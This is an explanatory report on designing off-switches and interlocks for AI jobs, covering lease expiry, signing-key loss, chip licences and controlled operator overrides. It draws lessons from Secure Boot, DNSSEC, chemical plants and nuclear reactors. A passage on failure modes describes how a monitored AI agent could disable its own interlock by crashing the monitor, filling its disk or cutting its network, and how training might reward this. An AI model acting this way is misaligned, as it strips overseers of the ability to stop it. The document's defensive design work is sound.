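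Only the June withdrawal resembles an emergency stop, and an existing feud between Anthropic and the administration complicates that case. Anthropic complied, negotiated and strengthened a classifier. Some of those cut off began to talk about alternatives. Nolan reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the withdrawal a "wake-up call" about depending on technology that another country could unplug, and that European officials renewed their calls for AI under their own control. These statements are weak evidence that customers will leave, because they don't show anyone buying a replacement.

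## How should an AI interlock handle expiry, lost keys and server failures?

The server that gives AI jobs permission to run can crash, a licence can lapse because nobody renewed it, and a company can lose the key that signs new licences. None of these faults means the AI is doing anything dangerous, but the interlock can't determine whether it is until someone repairs the fault. The interlock's designer has to decide beforehand whether the AI should stop, carry on, or carry on with fewer powers in the meantime.

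### Comparing the harm of running with the harm of stopping

A company can compare these options in five steps:

1. Estimate the harm from each hour of running without the interlock, assuming the failure was an accident.
2. Estimate the harm from each hour of stopping.
3. Work out how quickly each kind of harm grows.
4. Estimate the chance that somebody caused the failure on purpose, and the damage they could do before staff found out.
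5. Look for a degraded mode that blocks the most dangerous actions and keeps the most useful ones.

Suppose a company's AI agents do $2,000 worth of work an hour. Without the interlock, they have a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of causing an incident that costs $10 million, so keeping them running costs an average of $100 an hour. If every interlock failure were an accident, the agents should keep working. But if 1 failure in 1,000 is the start of an attack that does $10 million of damage within the hour, keeping them running for that hour costs another $10,000 on average. A degraded mode that cuts the agents off from the network might lose a quarter of their work and prevent nine-tenths of the damage.

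| First response | Work lost in the first hour | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | $0 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| Stop | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Degraded mode | $500 | $1,010 | $1,510 |

Letting the agents keep running would cost less than stopping them only if fewer than about 1 in 5,300 failures were deliberate, and few companies could be sure of that. Once staff have ruled out an attack, though, the expected damage falls back to $100 an hour, and the agents could resume full operation while engineers repair the interlock.

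The third step matters because harm rarely grows at a steady rate. A hospital that loses an AI assistant can work from paper for an hour with little trouble, but the danger to patients rises as test results and prescriptions pile up. Its interlock might therefore stop the assistant at first and restore limited service after an hour. An agent with access to secret data may do all its damage in the first few minutes of a leak, so it should stay off until its interlock works again.

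### When somebody can cause the failure

An interlock's design affects how likely its failures are to be deliberate. If it fails open, anyone who can break it can get past it, so attackers who learn this will try to break it. Langley made this objection to browsers that still connected when a revocation server didn't respond.

An AI agent may be able to break its own interlock, for instance by stopping the monitoring program, filling its disk or cutting its network connection. It could learn to do this without planning to escape. If attempts that happened to crash the monitor earned higher scores in training, reinforcement learning would make these crashes more common. Failing open is therefore unsafe wherever an attacker or the monitored AI could cause the failure.

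An interlock that fails closed gives people who want the service to stop, such as extortionists or a hostile government, a reason to attack its permission server, because knocking it out can halt every job that depends on it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that run only with renewed permission, and includes a security goal that nobody can use the mechanism to block legitimate work. A company can protect itself by running several permission servers in different places, keeping them off the public internet, and issuing permissions that outlast a short attack.

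### What happened when the Secure Boot certificates expired

Windows computers went through a large test of degraded mode in 2026. Before Windows loads, a check called Secure Boot makes the computer's firmware, its built-in startup software, refuse to run any boot software without a trusted signature. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), the original Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011, and replacing them was one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows computers and their suppliers.

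According to Notebookcheck, the certificate that authorises changes to the lists of trusted and banned boot software expired on 24 June, a second certificate on 27 June, and the one that signs Windows' own boot software on 19 October.

Computers without Microsoft's new Secure Boot certificates still started after the old certificate expired in June, because their firmware went on trusting everything Microsoft had already signed. If firmware treated expiry as a browser does, they would have refused to start. Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers your questions as Secure Boot is set to expire* (2026) reports Microsoft engineers' explanation that the company can no longer use the old certificate to sign new bans on boot software found to be malicious or vulnerable. A computer without the replacement still blocks software that was already banned, but may miss new threats.

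*Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 24 October that all the 2011 Secure Boot certificates had expired, and that computers without the new ones still started but no longer received security fixes for the boot process. Microsoft called this a "degraded security state".

Preparing to replace the certificates also caused false trips in another interlock, the Windows disk encryption system BitLocker. BitLocker requires a recovery key if the startup software appears to have changed, since the change might be tampering. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) describes firmware updates that made HP business computers require the key at every start, even after the user had entered it correctly. The fault could also prevent the new certificates from installing.

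The problems continued after the June deadline. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) covers a help session on 15 July. An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops said there that forcing the new certificates onto test machines triggered BitLocker recovery. Another had about 700 laptops that accepted some of the new certificates but not the one that authorises bans. People with working computers had little reason to attend, so these complaints don't show how common the faults were.

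Degraded mode gave Microsoft time to deal with known faults in some combinations of device and firmware. The company paused automatic installation of the new Secure Boot certificates on those computers, which remained usable. If expiry had stopped them from starting, Microsoft would have had to either risk the update or let them fail. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) confirms that owners can also install the new certificates after the old ones expire.

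The risk is that computers stay in this state for good. Some have firmware that can't take the new certificates, and their makers may no longer support them. The Windows Security app warns owners, which is better than the silent failure at Equifax, but owners have little reason to act while their computers work normally. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) tells owners not to turn off Secure Boot to get around the expiry. Another Microsoft support article (2026) explains that turning it off would leave the computer less secure than expired certificates do. Some owners of certain ASUS computers still had to turn it off briefly, because the computers would not accept an updated list of bans while it was on.

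Secure Boot's degraded mode reduces protection but lets the computer do almost everything it could before. That suits an office laptop, where the danger from new boot-level attacks grows gradually. For a powerful AI agent, it would usually be better to keep the protection and restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it read files but not change them or use the network.

### How long should a lease last?

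A longer lease lets an AI job keep running through a longer outage, but it also lets a dangerous job run longer after staff refuse to renew the lease.

If a permission server fails twelve times a year, for five minutes each time, a job that depends on it would lose an average of 56.5 minutes of work a year. This assumes that jobs have a 35-second lease, the same as the longest delay in OpenAI's Control Room, and request a new one only when the old one runs out. When an outage begins, a job has an average of 17.5 seconds left on its lease, so it is idle for the other 282.5 seconds of the outage.

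A ten-minute lease renewed after five minutes always has at least five minutes left, which is just enough to last through each outage. But if staff decide to stop a job just after its lease has been renewed, the job can run for another ten minutes.

| Lease | Renewed | Work lost in twelve 5-minute outages | Work lost in one 2-hour outage | Slowest stop by expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | at expiry | 56.5 minutes | about 2 hours | 35 seconds |
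| 10 minutes | after 5 minutes | none | about 1 hour 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | after 2 hours | none | none | 4 hours |
| 4 days | after 2 days | none | none | 4 days |

The 35-second lease wastes only about 0.01 per cent of the year. With the ten-minute lease, a dangerous job would run about 7.2 minutes longer on average after a decision to stop it. If staff make one such decision a year, the short lease is better when a minute of dangerous running does more than about eight times as much harm as an idle minute. If a large training run also loses an extra half-hour at each interruption because it has to restart from a saved copy, that threshold rises to about 58 times.

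The company can ease this conflict by sending a stop order directly to the job and keeping the ten-minute lease as a backstop in case the order fails. If the order stops the job within five seconds 99 times in 100, and the job otherwise runs until its lease expires, the average time to stop is about 9.5 seconds. Using the 35-second lease alone would take 17.5 seconds on average and would bring back the 56.5 minutes of idle time.

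That average may be misleading, because an order is most likely to fail when somebody is blocking it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lapsing licence is the only reliable way to remotely switch off a chip that someone else holds. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so they can block a stop signal, but they can't forge a renewal without the signing key. When choosing a backstop, the company should therefore assume that a dangerous job will sometimes run for its full lease.

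The stop order also needs a different route from the lease renewals. If both come from the same server, an outage leaves staff unable to stop a dangerous job until its lease runs out. When the server recovers, jobs should wait for random intervals before asking for new leases. Otherwise they could overload it, as the restarting copies of Google's Service Control overloaded their database.

### Renewing on time and recovering when renewal fails

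Somebody has to be responsible for each renewal. With Secure Boot, Microsoft supplied the certificates, computer makers supplied the firmware, and administrators installed both. Microsoft described its automatic updates as an assist rather than a guarantee, and held customers ultimately responsible. But some customers at the July session had followed the official instructions and still needed a repair that only Microsoft or the manufacturer could make. For an AI interlock, a named team should be responsible, because a single employee may leave before the next renewal, and that team should have the power to fix the whole process.

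That team should renew the certificate early enough to fix the problem if the first attempt fails. Starting 30 days before expiry, as MIT did, is early enough only if the first failure triggers an alert to someone. The alert should come from a system that doesn't rely on the same certificate.

Staggering renewals limits the damage if one goes wrong. Microsoft's engineers advised administrators to try the Secure Boot update on one representative computer of each model or firmware version, and wait for it to succeed before updating the rest. An AI company could likewise renew the certificate on one permission server, check that jobs still get their leases, and renew the other servers over the following days.

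Even when a renewal is reported as successful, the team should connect from outside, as an ordinary client would, and check which certificate the server presents and whether the client can follow the chain to a root. This check would have caught the missing intermediate certificate that APNIC described and Certainly's expired test pages. Tests of an interlock should also include an expired lease, to confirm that the job stops.

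The repair must also be possible while the interlock is down. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates computers use to recognise the Windows Update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Computers without the replacements will lose access to Windows Update, which is the usual way to get the replacements. Owners of supported versions will still be able to download the necessary update from a separate Microsoft website.

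Facebook had a much harder recovery on 4 October 2021, when its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. By the company's account, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected its data centres after a bug in a checking tool let the command through. Facebook's domain name servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, which normally steers users away from a faulty location. This time they all withdrew at once. The failure also broke the internal tools engineers needed for the repair, so staff had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

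An AI company should therefore keep a way into its permission servers that depends on neither those servers nor the AI models they control. This backup route might include a separate network, printed instructions and door locks that work without the main login system. Staff should rehearse using it with the normal tools switched off, to find dependencies that nobody knew to include in the instructions.

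### Does frequent renewal make outages less likely?

The move to 47-day web certificates by 2029 is partly an attempt to force website owners to automate renewal. If someone renewing by hand forgets 2 per cent of the time, the chance of an expiry in a given year is roughly 2 per cent with 398-day certificates and 15 per cent with 47-day ones. A program that fails once in 1,000 renewals would reduce the 47-day figure to about 0.8 per cent. The shorter lifetime therefore reduces expiries only for owners whose automated renewals fail less than about an eighth as often as their manual ones.

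One objection is that not everyone can automate renewal. An old appliance may accept a new certificate only when someone uploads it by hand, and its owner will have more chances to miss a deadline. Automation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did at MIT and Certainly.

Supporters can reply that rare renewals hide failures for much longer. Secure Boot's first large certificate replacement came after 15 years, and it exposed firmware that ignored updates on some computers and restarted BitLocker recovery on others. According to one administrator, HP had to drop some older models from its supported list because their memory couldn't hold the new certificates. Regular trial replacements might have revealed such faults while manufacturers were still updating the affected models. With 47-day certificates, a fault in the renewal program shows up within weeks, probably while the people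 who wrote it still remember how it works.

The reply is convincing for ordinary websites, where a program can install a certificate and quickly reverse a mistake. It is less convincing for devices that need new firmware, because each renewal could stop some of them from starting. The maximum lifetime falls to 100 days in March 2027, which will show how well owners cope before the final reduction.

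Leases on AI jobs are renewed far more often than web certificates. A ten-minute lease renewed every five minutes goes through 288 renewals a day, so a fault would appear almost at once. But every lease depends on the permission server's own certificate and signing key, which are much easier to forget because staff may replace them only once a year or less.

### Losing a key, and replacing one safely

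If a company loses its only signing key, it can't issue any more leases. Backup copies prevent this, but each one gives a thief another chance to steal the key and keep any job running. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends storing encrypted backups in different places and suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign.

Suppose five organisations each hold something needed for signing, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing it and a 5 per cent chance of having it stolen.

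| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation holds the only key | 5% | 5% |
| Five hold usable copies of one key | about 1 in 3 million | 23% |
| Five hold different keys, and all must sign | 23% | about 1 in 3 million |
| Five hold different keys, and any three can sign | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of five signatures makes both loss and theft about 40 times less likely than with a single key. The improvement would be smaller if all five keys used the same storage device or cloud provider.

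Replacing a key is safest when clients trust both the old and new keys for a while. The company first gives the new public key to every client, then starts signing with the new private key, and removes the old key only when nothing depends on it. The order matters because clients reject signatures from a key they don't trust. With Secure Boot, for example, a computer won't start if Windows has switched to boot software with the new signature but the firmware trusts only the old certificate. Resetting the firmware to factory settings can cause this by removing the new certificate, and the owner then needs a USB drive to restore it.

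Companies that start many computers over a network could see the same failure across a whole office. Microsoft's engineers told them to keep the old boot software until every computer trusted the new signature. But some manufacturers had begun to sell computers that trusted only the new certificates and couldn't use the old boot software. Windows Latest suggested keeping two USB sticks during the transition, one for each signature. From late 2024, Dell avoided the problem on its new computers by including both sets of certificates.

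To decide when to switch, a company needs to know how many clients have the new key. The domain name system has a root key that lets resolvers, the programs that look up internet addresses, check that answers are genuine. A resolver without the current key can reject every answer, which cuts its users off from most of the internet. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, planned the first change of this key for October 2017. It postponed the change two weeks beforehand because a new reporting feature had shown that some resolvers still trusted only the old key. It made the switch on 11 October 2018, with little disruption.

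The reports were imperfect, since only some resolvers sent them and a resolver might serve thousands of people or none. ICANN could wait because nobody was known to have stolen the old key. If someone had, each day of delay would have helped the thief, and it might have been better to switch at once and accept some outages. An AI company should therefore measure continuously which jobs and chips have the next key, so that it knows in advance how much an emergency switch would disrupt.

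### Licences for AI chips

Proposed renewable chip licences would raise all these problems at once, because the chips may be abroad and owned by someone who wants to defeat the licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on each data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its software and, where required, its operating licence were up to date.

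*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing, which existing chips might support through a firmware update. A regulator signs a small file that identifies one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time its operations. The chip checks the signature, records that it has used the licence, and counts down. At zero, it looks for another licence and stops computing if it finds none.

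The example licence allows a million billion cycles, which would last nearly six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The countdown counts cycles used, not days, so a chip that sits in a warehouse for a year still has its allowance. A regulator that stops issuing licences therefore can't be certain that every chip will be off by a given date.

#### Who signs

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licence. Petrie (2024) argues that manufacturers could deliver licences but shouldn't approve them, because refusing a customer is bad publicity and they might approve too readily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the decision to a national regulator or a treaty body, which could approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them when the risk is high.

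If chips needed a licence signed by one particular government, that government could shut down data centres in other countries. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly an order from one government could cut off users everywhere. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest accepting a licence from any one of several governments, or requiring signatures from a majority or all of them. Accepting any one signature lets a government keep its own chips running whatever the others think, while requiring all of them lets any government stop everyone's chips by not signing. A majority is a reasonable compromise because, as with three of five signatures, no single signer can approve or block a licence alone.

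Replacing the signing key may be even harder than with Secure Boot. Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip and builds the authority's public key permanently into their circuits. This stops an owner from substituting a different key, but it also stops the authority from adding one later. If the authority lost every copy of its private key, the chips would be permanently useless, and anyone who stole the key could license the chips for as long as they lasted. Building in spare public keys from the start, and storing the matching private keys separately, would protect against loss but not theft, because the chips would still accept the stolen key. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests, would limit how many chips a lost or stolen key affected.

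#### What a missed renewal stops

Proposals for handling an expired licence range from a complete shutdown to restricted service. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a chip can make itself inoperable when its licence expires. Petrie's 2024 design blocks all computation until it receives a valid licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a degraded mode called a baseline ruleset, which would always allow certain uses, such as work on small groups of chips or running a particular model with approved safeguards. A hospital that missed a renewal could keep using an approved model, while a company with thousands of chips couldn't train a new one.

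Of these options, the baseline ruleset handles a forgotten renewal best, and it also limits a government's power over other countries' chips. But a smuggler would still get some use from stolen chips, and an approved model might later prove dangerous. The chip's designers couldn't reliably withdraw that approval, because an owner could refuse to install a stricter ruleset, so they should approve very little at first.

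#### How long a grace period to allow

Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. It also suggests emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device. Physical delivery is practical. If each chip has 1,000 security blocks and each block sends a 16-byte random number with its request, the random numbers from 100,000 chips total 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

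But a power cut would end the grace period early. In this design, every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, and a new licence must match a random number that the block has just generated, so the owner can't store licences in advance. If a storm cut off both the power and the network, the chips would stay idle after the power returned until someone delivered new licences, even if the old ones still had days left when the power failed.

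The 2024 design avoids this by letting a chip store several licences, but an owner could then hoard them to keep the chip running after the regulator stopped issuing more. Three stored ten-day licences would allow 30 days of use. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for proof that the chip has used its earlier ones.

The right grace period depends on the purpose of the licence. It can be long if the aim is to discourage smuggling. A 60-day licence renewed after 30 days would keep a chip running through a month-long failure of the licensing service, and a thief would get at most 60 days' use, about 3 per cent of a five-year working life. Sixty days is far too long if the aim is to stop a dangerous training run, and even a few days may be too long. A cooperative data centre can halt its own jobs within seconds by other means, so chip licences are more useful as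 a backstop against owners who won't cooperate.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would also require chips to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working, and would let the authority change that interval as the danger changes. HP's laptops show the risk of compulsory updates. A faulty update could stop healthy chips, but skipping it would also stop them at the deadline. The authority would need to test each update on a few chips of every type and extend the deadline if those chips failed.

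There is still time to settle these questions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the built-in meters that many of these proposals need are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. A mistake in a chip's circuits would last until the owner replaced the chip, compared with at most 47 days for a mistake in a web certificate under the 2029 rules.

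## How can operators be allowed to override an interlock without losing its protection?

An operator who is sure that an interlock has tripped falsely wants to restart the system. If the rules provide no way to do so, the operator must either wait for a repair or work around the interlock. Process plants, nuclear reactors and the domain name system all permit some bypasses, under conditions meant to limit the scope and duration of each one.

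### Why a ban hides bypasses

When a sensor keeps stopping a production line for no reason, a maintenance engineer may wire around it. FMJ's *Read the Signs* warns that "temporary" workarounds almost always become permanent. If nobody records the change, later safety reviewers will assume that the original protection is still there. The article mentions a fire at a site where bypass switches were still on.

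A ban on bypasses leaves the engineer with the same reason to wire around the sensor and adds a reason to hide the bypass. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports that the country's workplace safety regulator considers the bypassing of safety devices widespread in engineering, and that it often recurs in the same organisations. Neither article compares sites that ban bypasses with sites that manage them, so the case against a ban rests on experience and on people's incentives. A ban can work if people can't reach the interlock, just as website owners can't reach the expiry check in a visitor's browser.

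Internet providers face a similar problem with DNSSEC, the signatures that resolvers use to check internet addresses. If a website's owner lets a signature expire, resolvers that check signatures can't find the site, while others still can. According to *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors* (Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues, 2015), customers then tend to blame their provider, and some switch to a resolver that doesn't check. If the provider refuses to make a small exception for the site, the complaints may even push it to stop checking signatures for everyone.

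### Removing the reason first

Under the ISO standard for machine guards, designers consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from an interlock manufacturer, describes a four-step process. Designers first meet the basic requirements for installing the device, then assess whether anyone would still have a motive to defeat it. If so, they try to remove the motive, and if some of it remains, they add obstacles, such as a switch that responds only to a specially coded part on the guard.

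ISO (2007) noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat a guard. Similarly, if an AI company's monitor paused an agent whenever engineers loaded new test data, the company could add a loading mode with no network access so that they could finish without overriding the monitor.

According to ISO, the current standard also counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the "readily available objects" that people might use to defeat an interlock. For an AI interlock, an override password in a shared file is equivalent to an uncontrolled spare key.

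### Bypasses in process plants

Some bypasses are unavoidable because staff have to test and repair safety equipment while a plant is running. The international standard IEC 61511 sets conditions for bypasses in chemical plants and similar sites, and Elliott quotes the main ones in *A bypass by any name is risky*. A plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures provide enough protection. Operators must know the maximum time allowed, and locks or passwords must prevent unauthorised use. The standard also suggests limiting how many bypasses can be active at once.

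Kenexis, a consultancy, says the best substitute for an overridden interlock is another device that does the same job. If there isn't one, a person has to take over, with written instructions on which reading to watch, the level at which to act, and what to do. The plant must also check that the person would have enough time to act before an accident.

Kenexis recommends requiring several departments to approve a bypass and sending reminders when it runs past its time limit. Kenexis sells software for this, as does Elliott's employer, Schneider Electric. One feature of Schneider's product stops an operator from ending a bypass if the readings would immediately trip the plant. This prevents an accidental shutdown, but it also keeps the protection off when the readings would trigger it.

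The time limits can be arbitrary. Ed Marszal, Kenexis's president and a long-standing member of the US committee on the standard, says the customary 72-hour limit for a repair was set so that a device that fails on Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift. Engineers do include the 72 hours in their risk calculations, so the limit has a purpose, but an AI company has no reason to copy the number.

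### Time limits at nuclear reactors

The licence of a US nuclear reactor specifies which safety equipment must work and how long the reactor may run without it. *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter from the US nuclear regulator (NRC) to all operators, calls this period a "temporary relaxation" of the rule that no single failure may remove a protection. A reactor could run for 72 hours with one emergency diesel generator out of service, or for 24 hours with both required connections to the outside grid out of service.

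The letter also forbade dangerous combinations of outages. If one generator was out and something in the other generator's half of the plant was also broken, the longer limit no longer applied. Operators of pressurised-water reactors then had an hour to bring the reactor to standby, and 37 hours in all to cool it down. To catch such combinations, staff had to check their logs as soon as they found a fault and before deliberately taking anything out of service.

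Operators get less time to restore more important equipment. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, gives the example of four tanks that push water into the reactor if a cooling pipe breaks. Three tanks are enough to protect the fuel, but the design assumes that the water from one will escape through the break. With another tank out of service, only two would be left. Operators therefore have 24 hours to restore the tank, and must otherwise shut the reactor down within six more. If two tanks are out of service, they have seven hours to shut it down.

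A short outage of a safety system adds little risk if accidents happen at random. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the chance that it breaks during a particular 24-hour tank outage is about 1 in 3.65 million. That reasoning is weaker for AI because an attacker can wait until an interlock is bypassed.

#### Who may grant an exception

Who may approve a departure from a reactor's licence depends on the reason for it. In an emergency, US federal regulations (eCFR) allow staff to depart from the licence if the public's safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect the public as well. At existing plants, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

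An operator who merely thinks a shutdown would be pointless has to ask the regulator. NRC staff may choose not to enforce a limit if compliance would disturb the plant unnecessarily, according to NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. Under NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the noncompliance must be unanticipated and temporary, and the shutdown must bring no corresponding safety benefit.

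The rules are stricter once a reactor has exceeded a safety limit, such as one that protects the barriers around its fuel. eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires the operator to shut the reactor down and keep it off until the NRC authorises a restart.

### Suspending one check for one domain

A negative trust anchor is a bypass for DNSSEC. It makes a resolver stop checking signatures for one domain, such as example.com, and for the names below it. The resolver still checks .com and every other domain.

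Before adding an exception, trained staff must confirm that the domain's owner has made a mistake, because an attacker who had taken over the domain could cause the same failure. Ebersman and colleagues suggest comparing the domain's answers around the world and with its past records. If the fault looks the same everywhere and the domain's address hasn't changed, it is probably a mistake. Staff should also try to contact the owner. No checklist can settle every case, so the rules forbid software from adding the exception automatically.

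The exception must expire by itself, normally within a week. In BIND, a widely used resolver program, it lasts an hour unless someone sets a longer time. The resolver should also keep testing the domain and remove the exception early once the signatures work again. The provider should consider publishing when each exception began and ended, because the resolver's answers don't show that an exception is in place.

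The three systems have much in common, but each has a gap.

| Term | Process plant | US reactor | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | One safety function | Listed equipment, if the backup works | One domain and the names below it |
| End | Set maximum time | Hours or days, then shutdown | Automatic, normally within a week |
| Approver | Several departments | Licence terms, senior operator or regulator, depending on the reason | Trained staff |
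| Record | Bypass shown to operators | Logs and reports to the regulator | Public notice suggested |
| Substitute protection | Required | Remaining equipment | None |

Only the DNSSEC exception ends automatically. In a plant or a reactor, people have to notice that the time is up and act. But users of a domain whose DNSSEC check is suspended have no substitute protection, so their safety depends on staff having correctly ruled out an attack. An AI company can combine automatic expiry with substitute protection.

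### Rules for an AI off-switch

Suppose a monitor stops a research job because it has misclassified the company's backup server as an outside address. A narrow override would let the job contact that server while every other rule stayed on. Switching off the monitor for the whole job would also fix the false trip, but it would leave nothing to detect a real escape.

#### Who may approve

An override should require approval from both an engineer who has found the cause of the trip and an on-duty safety officer who doesn't report to the manager of the stopped job. The researcher whose deadline is at risk can request an override but can't grant it. If neither the safety officer nor a deputy answers, the job stays stopped.

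The monitored model must have no part in approving an override and no access to the credentials that activate it. The same applies to other copies of the model, which may share its faults. This separation is hard to maintain because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and the engineer may be relying on a model's account of what happened. The engineer should check the original logs before approving the override.

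Emergencies need a quicker way to approve an override. If stopping an AI system would endanger hospital patients, a senior person on duty could alone approve a restricted service for an hour, and a second person could review the decision afterwards. As at a reactor, this should be allowed only to protect people, never to avoid losing revenue.

#### What runs in the meantime

An override should let only the stopped job resume, preferably in a degraded mode that blocks the most dangerous actions. While a check is off, someone has to do its work. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each, the reviewer can check only three a minute. The company would have to slow the agent to that rate or let it skip review only for actions that can't do harm.

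#### When the override ends

An override should have a time limit, and the job should stop when the time runs out unless the interlock is working again. The company can set the limit based on how much risk it will accept. For example, if an unprotected job has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident each hour, a company that accepts an added risk of about 1 in 10,000 can allow ten hours.

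A time limit offers much less protection if the trip was genuine. If there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that the job was doing something dangerous when it stopped, restarting it carries ten times as much risk as the ten hours do, and the harm may come in the first few minutes. Staff therefore have to find the cause of the trip before they approve even a short override.

Each renewal should need approval from someone more senior, and the company should cap the total override hours per month. Otherwise a team could make a four-hour exception permanent by renewing it six times a day. If the job really has crossed a critical boundary, no one should be able to override the interlock. The job should stay off until people outside the project have approved a repair, like a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit.

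### Will companies use any override they have?

A sceptic would say that companies will abandon these conditions under the pressure of a product launch, because the safety officer works for the same company as everyone else and each approval makes the next one easier to justify. Older industries offer some support for this view. The 72-hour repair limit in process plants was chosen for convenience. Even the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found in May 1994 that its own staff had applied the policy on waiving reactor limits inconsistently, and it set up a team to review the practice.

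The commercial pressure would remain even without an override, though. Managers who can't get an exception for one job may demand a less sensitive monitor, which weakens protection for every job, or engineers may find a way to bypass the monitor. An official override at least leaves a record. Its conditions also make it less attractive, because a job that has to run slowly, without a network and while a reviewer watches, saves less money than one with its monitor quietly disabled.

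This reply is convincing only if the approver can refuse without suffering for it. A reactor operator who wants to avoid a pointless shutdown has to persuade an outside regulator, but an AI company has no such regulator to ask about its research jobs. It could give the decision to a safety team that reports to the board, but that team would be less independent than a regulator.

The sceptic is right about the most dangerous systems. If one wrong override could be catastrophic and a false stop only leaves chips idle, the company can keep the job off until the interlock works. Overrides make more sense for systems that people depend on from hour to hour.

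Time limits may also be loosened for good reasons. The NRC later prepared a standard way for some plants to extend one limit from 72 hours to seven days. The limit applied to half of a system that sprays water inside the reactor building. The NRC published the proposal and based it on technical analyses. An AI company that wants longer overrides could likewise be required to publish its reasons before the change, instead of granting itself repeated extensions.

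### Restarting faster without detecting less

People have less reason to override an interlock when false trips waste little time. If a monitor falsely stops a training run six times a month for four hours each time, the run loses 24 hours a month. Halving either the number of false stops or their length would save 12 of those hours.

The two improvements can affect safety differently. The easiest way to reduce false stops is to make the monitor less sensitive, which might raise the share of dangers it misses from 5 to 10 per cent. A faster restart does not change the monitor.

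| Stage | Now | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Waiting for an approver | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reloading and restarting the run | 120 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Total | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The time for finding the cause stays the same on purpose, because staff who rushed it might restart a job that the monitor had been right to stop. The savings come from having an approver on call and from saving copies of the run more often. If a better monitor later halved the number of false stops without missing more dangers, the loss would fall to six hours a month.

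A quick restart can cause another outage. OpenAI describes one such case on its status page. A protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many computers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. An interlock should therefore discard old instructions before a restart, as well as stagger the jobs.

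According to OpenAI's August post, when the company restarted research after the Hugging Face break-in, it examined each paused workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving jobs to more secure systems. Reviewing workloads individually takes longer than restarting everything together, but jobs that are ready don't have to wait for the rest.

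### Measuring whether the protection is wearing away

A company can track erosion with five measures, but each one can mislead if read alone.

| Measure | Possible sign of erosion | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False trips | A sudden fall | A more accurate monitor |
| Hours bypassed | A steady rise, or repeated renewals | One long repair |
| Restart time | A fall because staff investigate less | An approver on call |
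| Live tests | A test job runs when it should stop | A faulty test |
| Overrides later judged wrong | A rising share, or none because nobody checks | Unusually difficult cases |

Suppose that false trips fall from 18 to 9 between one 13-week quarter and the next, while the hours bypassed rise from 20 to 1,000. The monitor is then off for 46 per cent of the second quarter, and false trips per 1,000 hours of monitoring fall only from 8.3 to 7.6. Nearly all of the drop in false trips comes from switching the monitor off. By the earlier formula for bypasses, protection would now fail at least 46 per cent of the time.

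Hidden bypasses don't appear in the recorded hours, so the company also needs live tests. DNSSEC has a simple test in the domain dnssec-failed.org, which has deliberately broken signatures. A resolver that can find it isn't checking signatures properly. An AI company could similarly run a harmless job that breaks a rule, so the interlock should always stop it. If the job keeps running and there is no override on record, either the interlock is broken or somebody has bypassed it.

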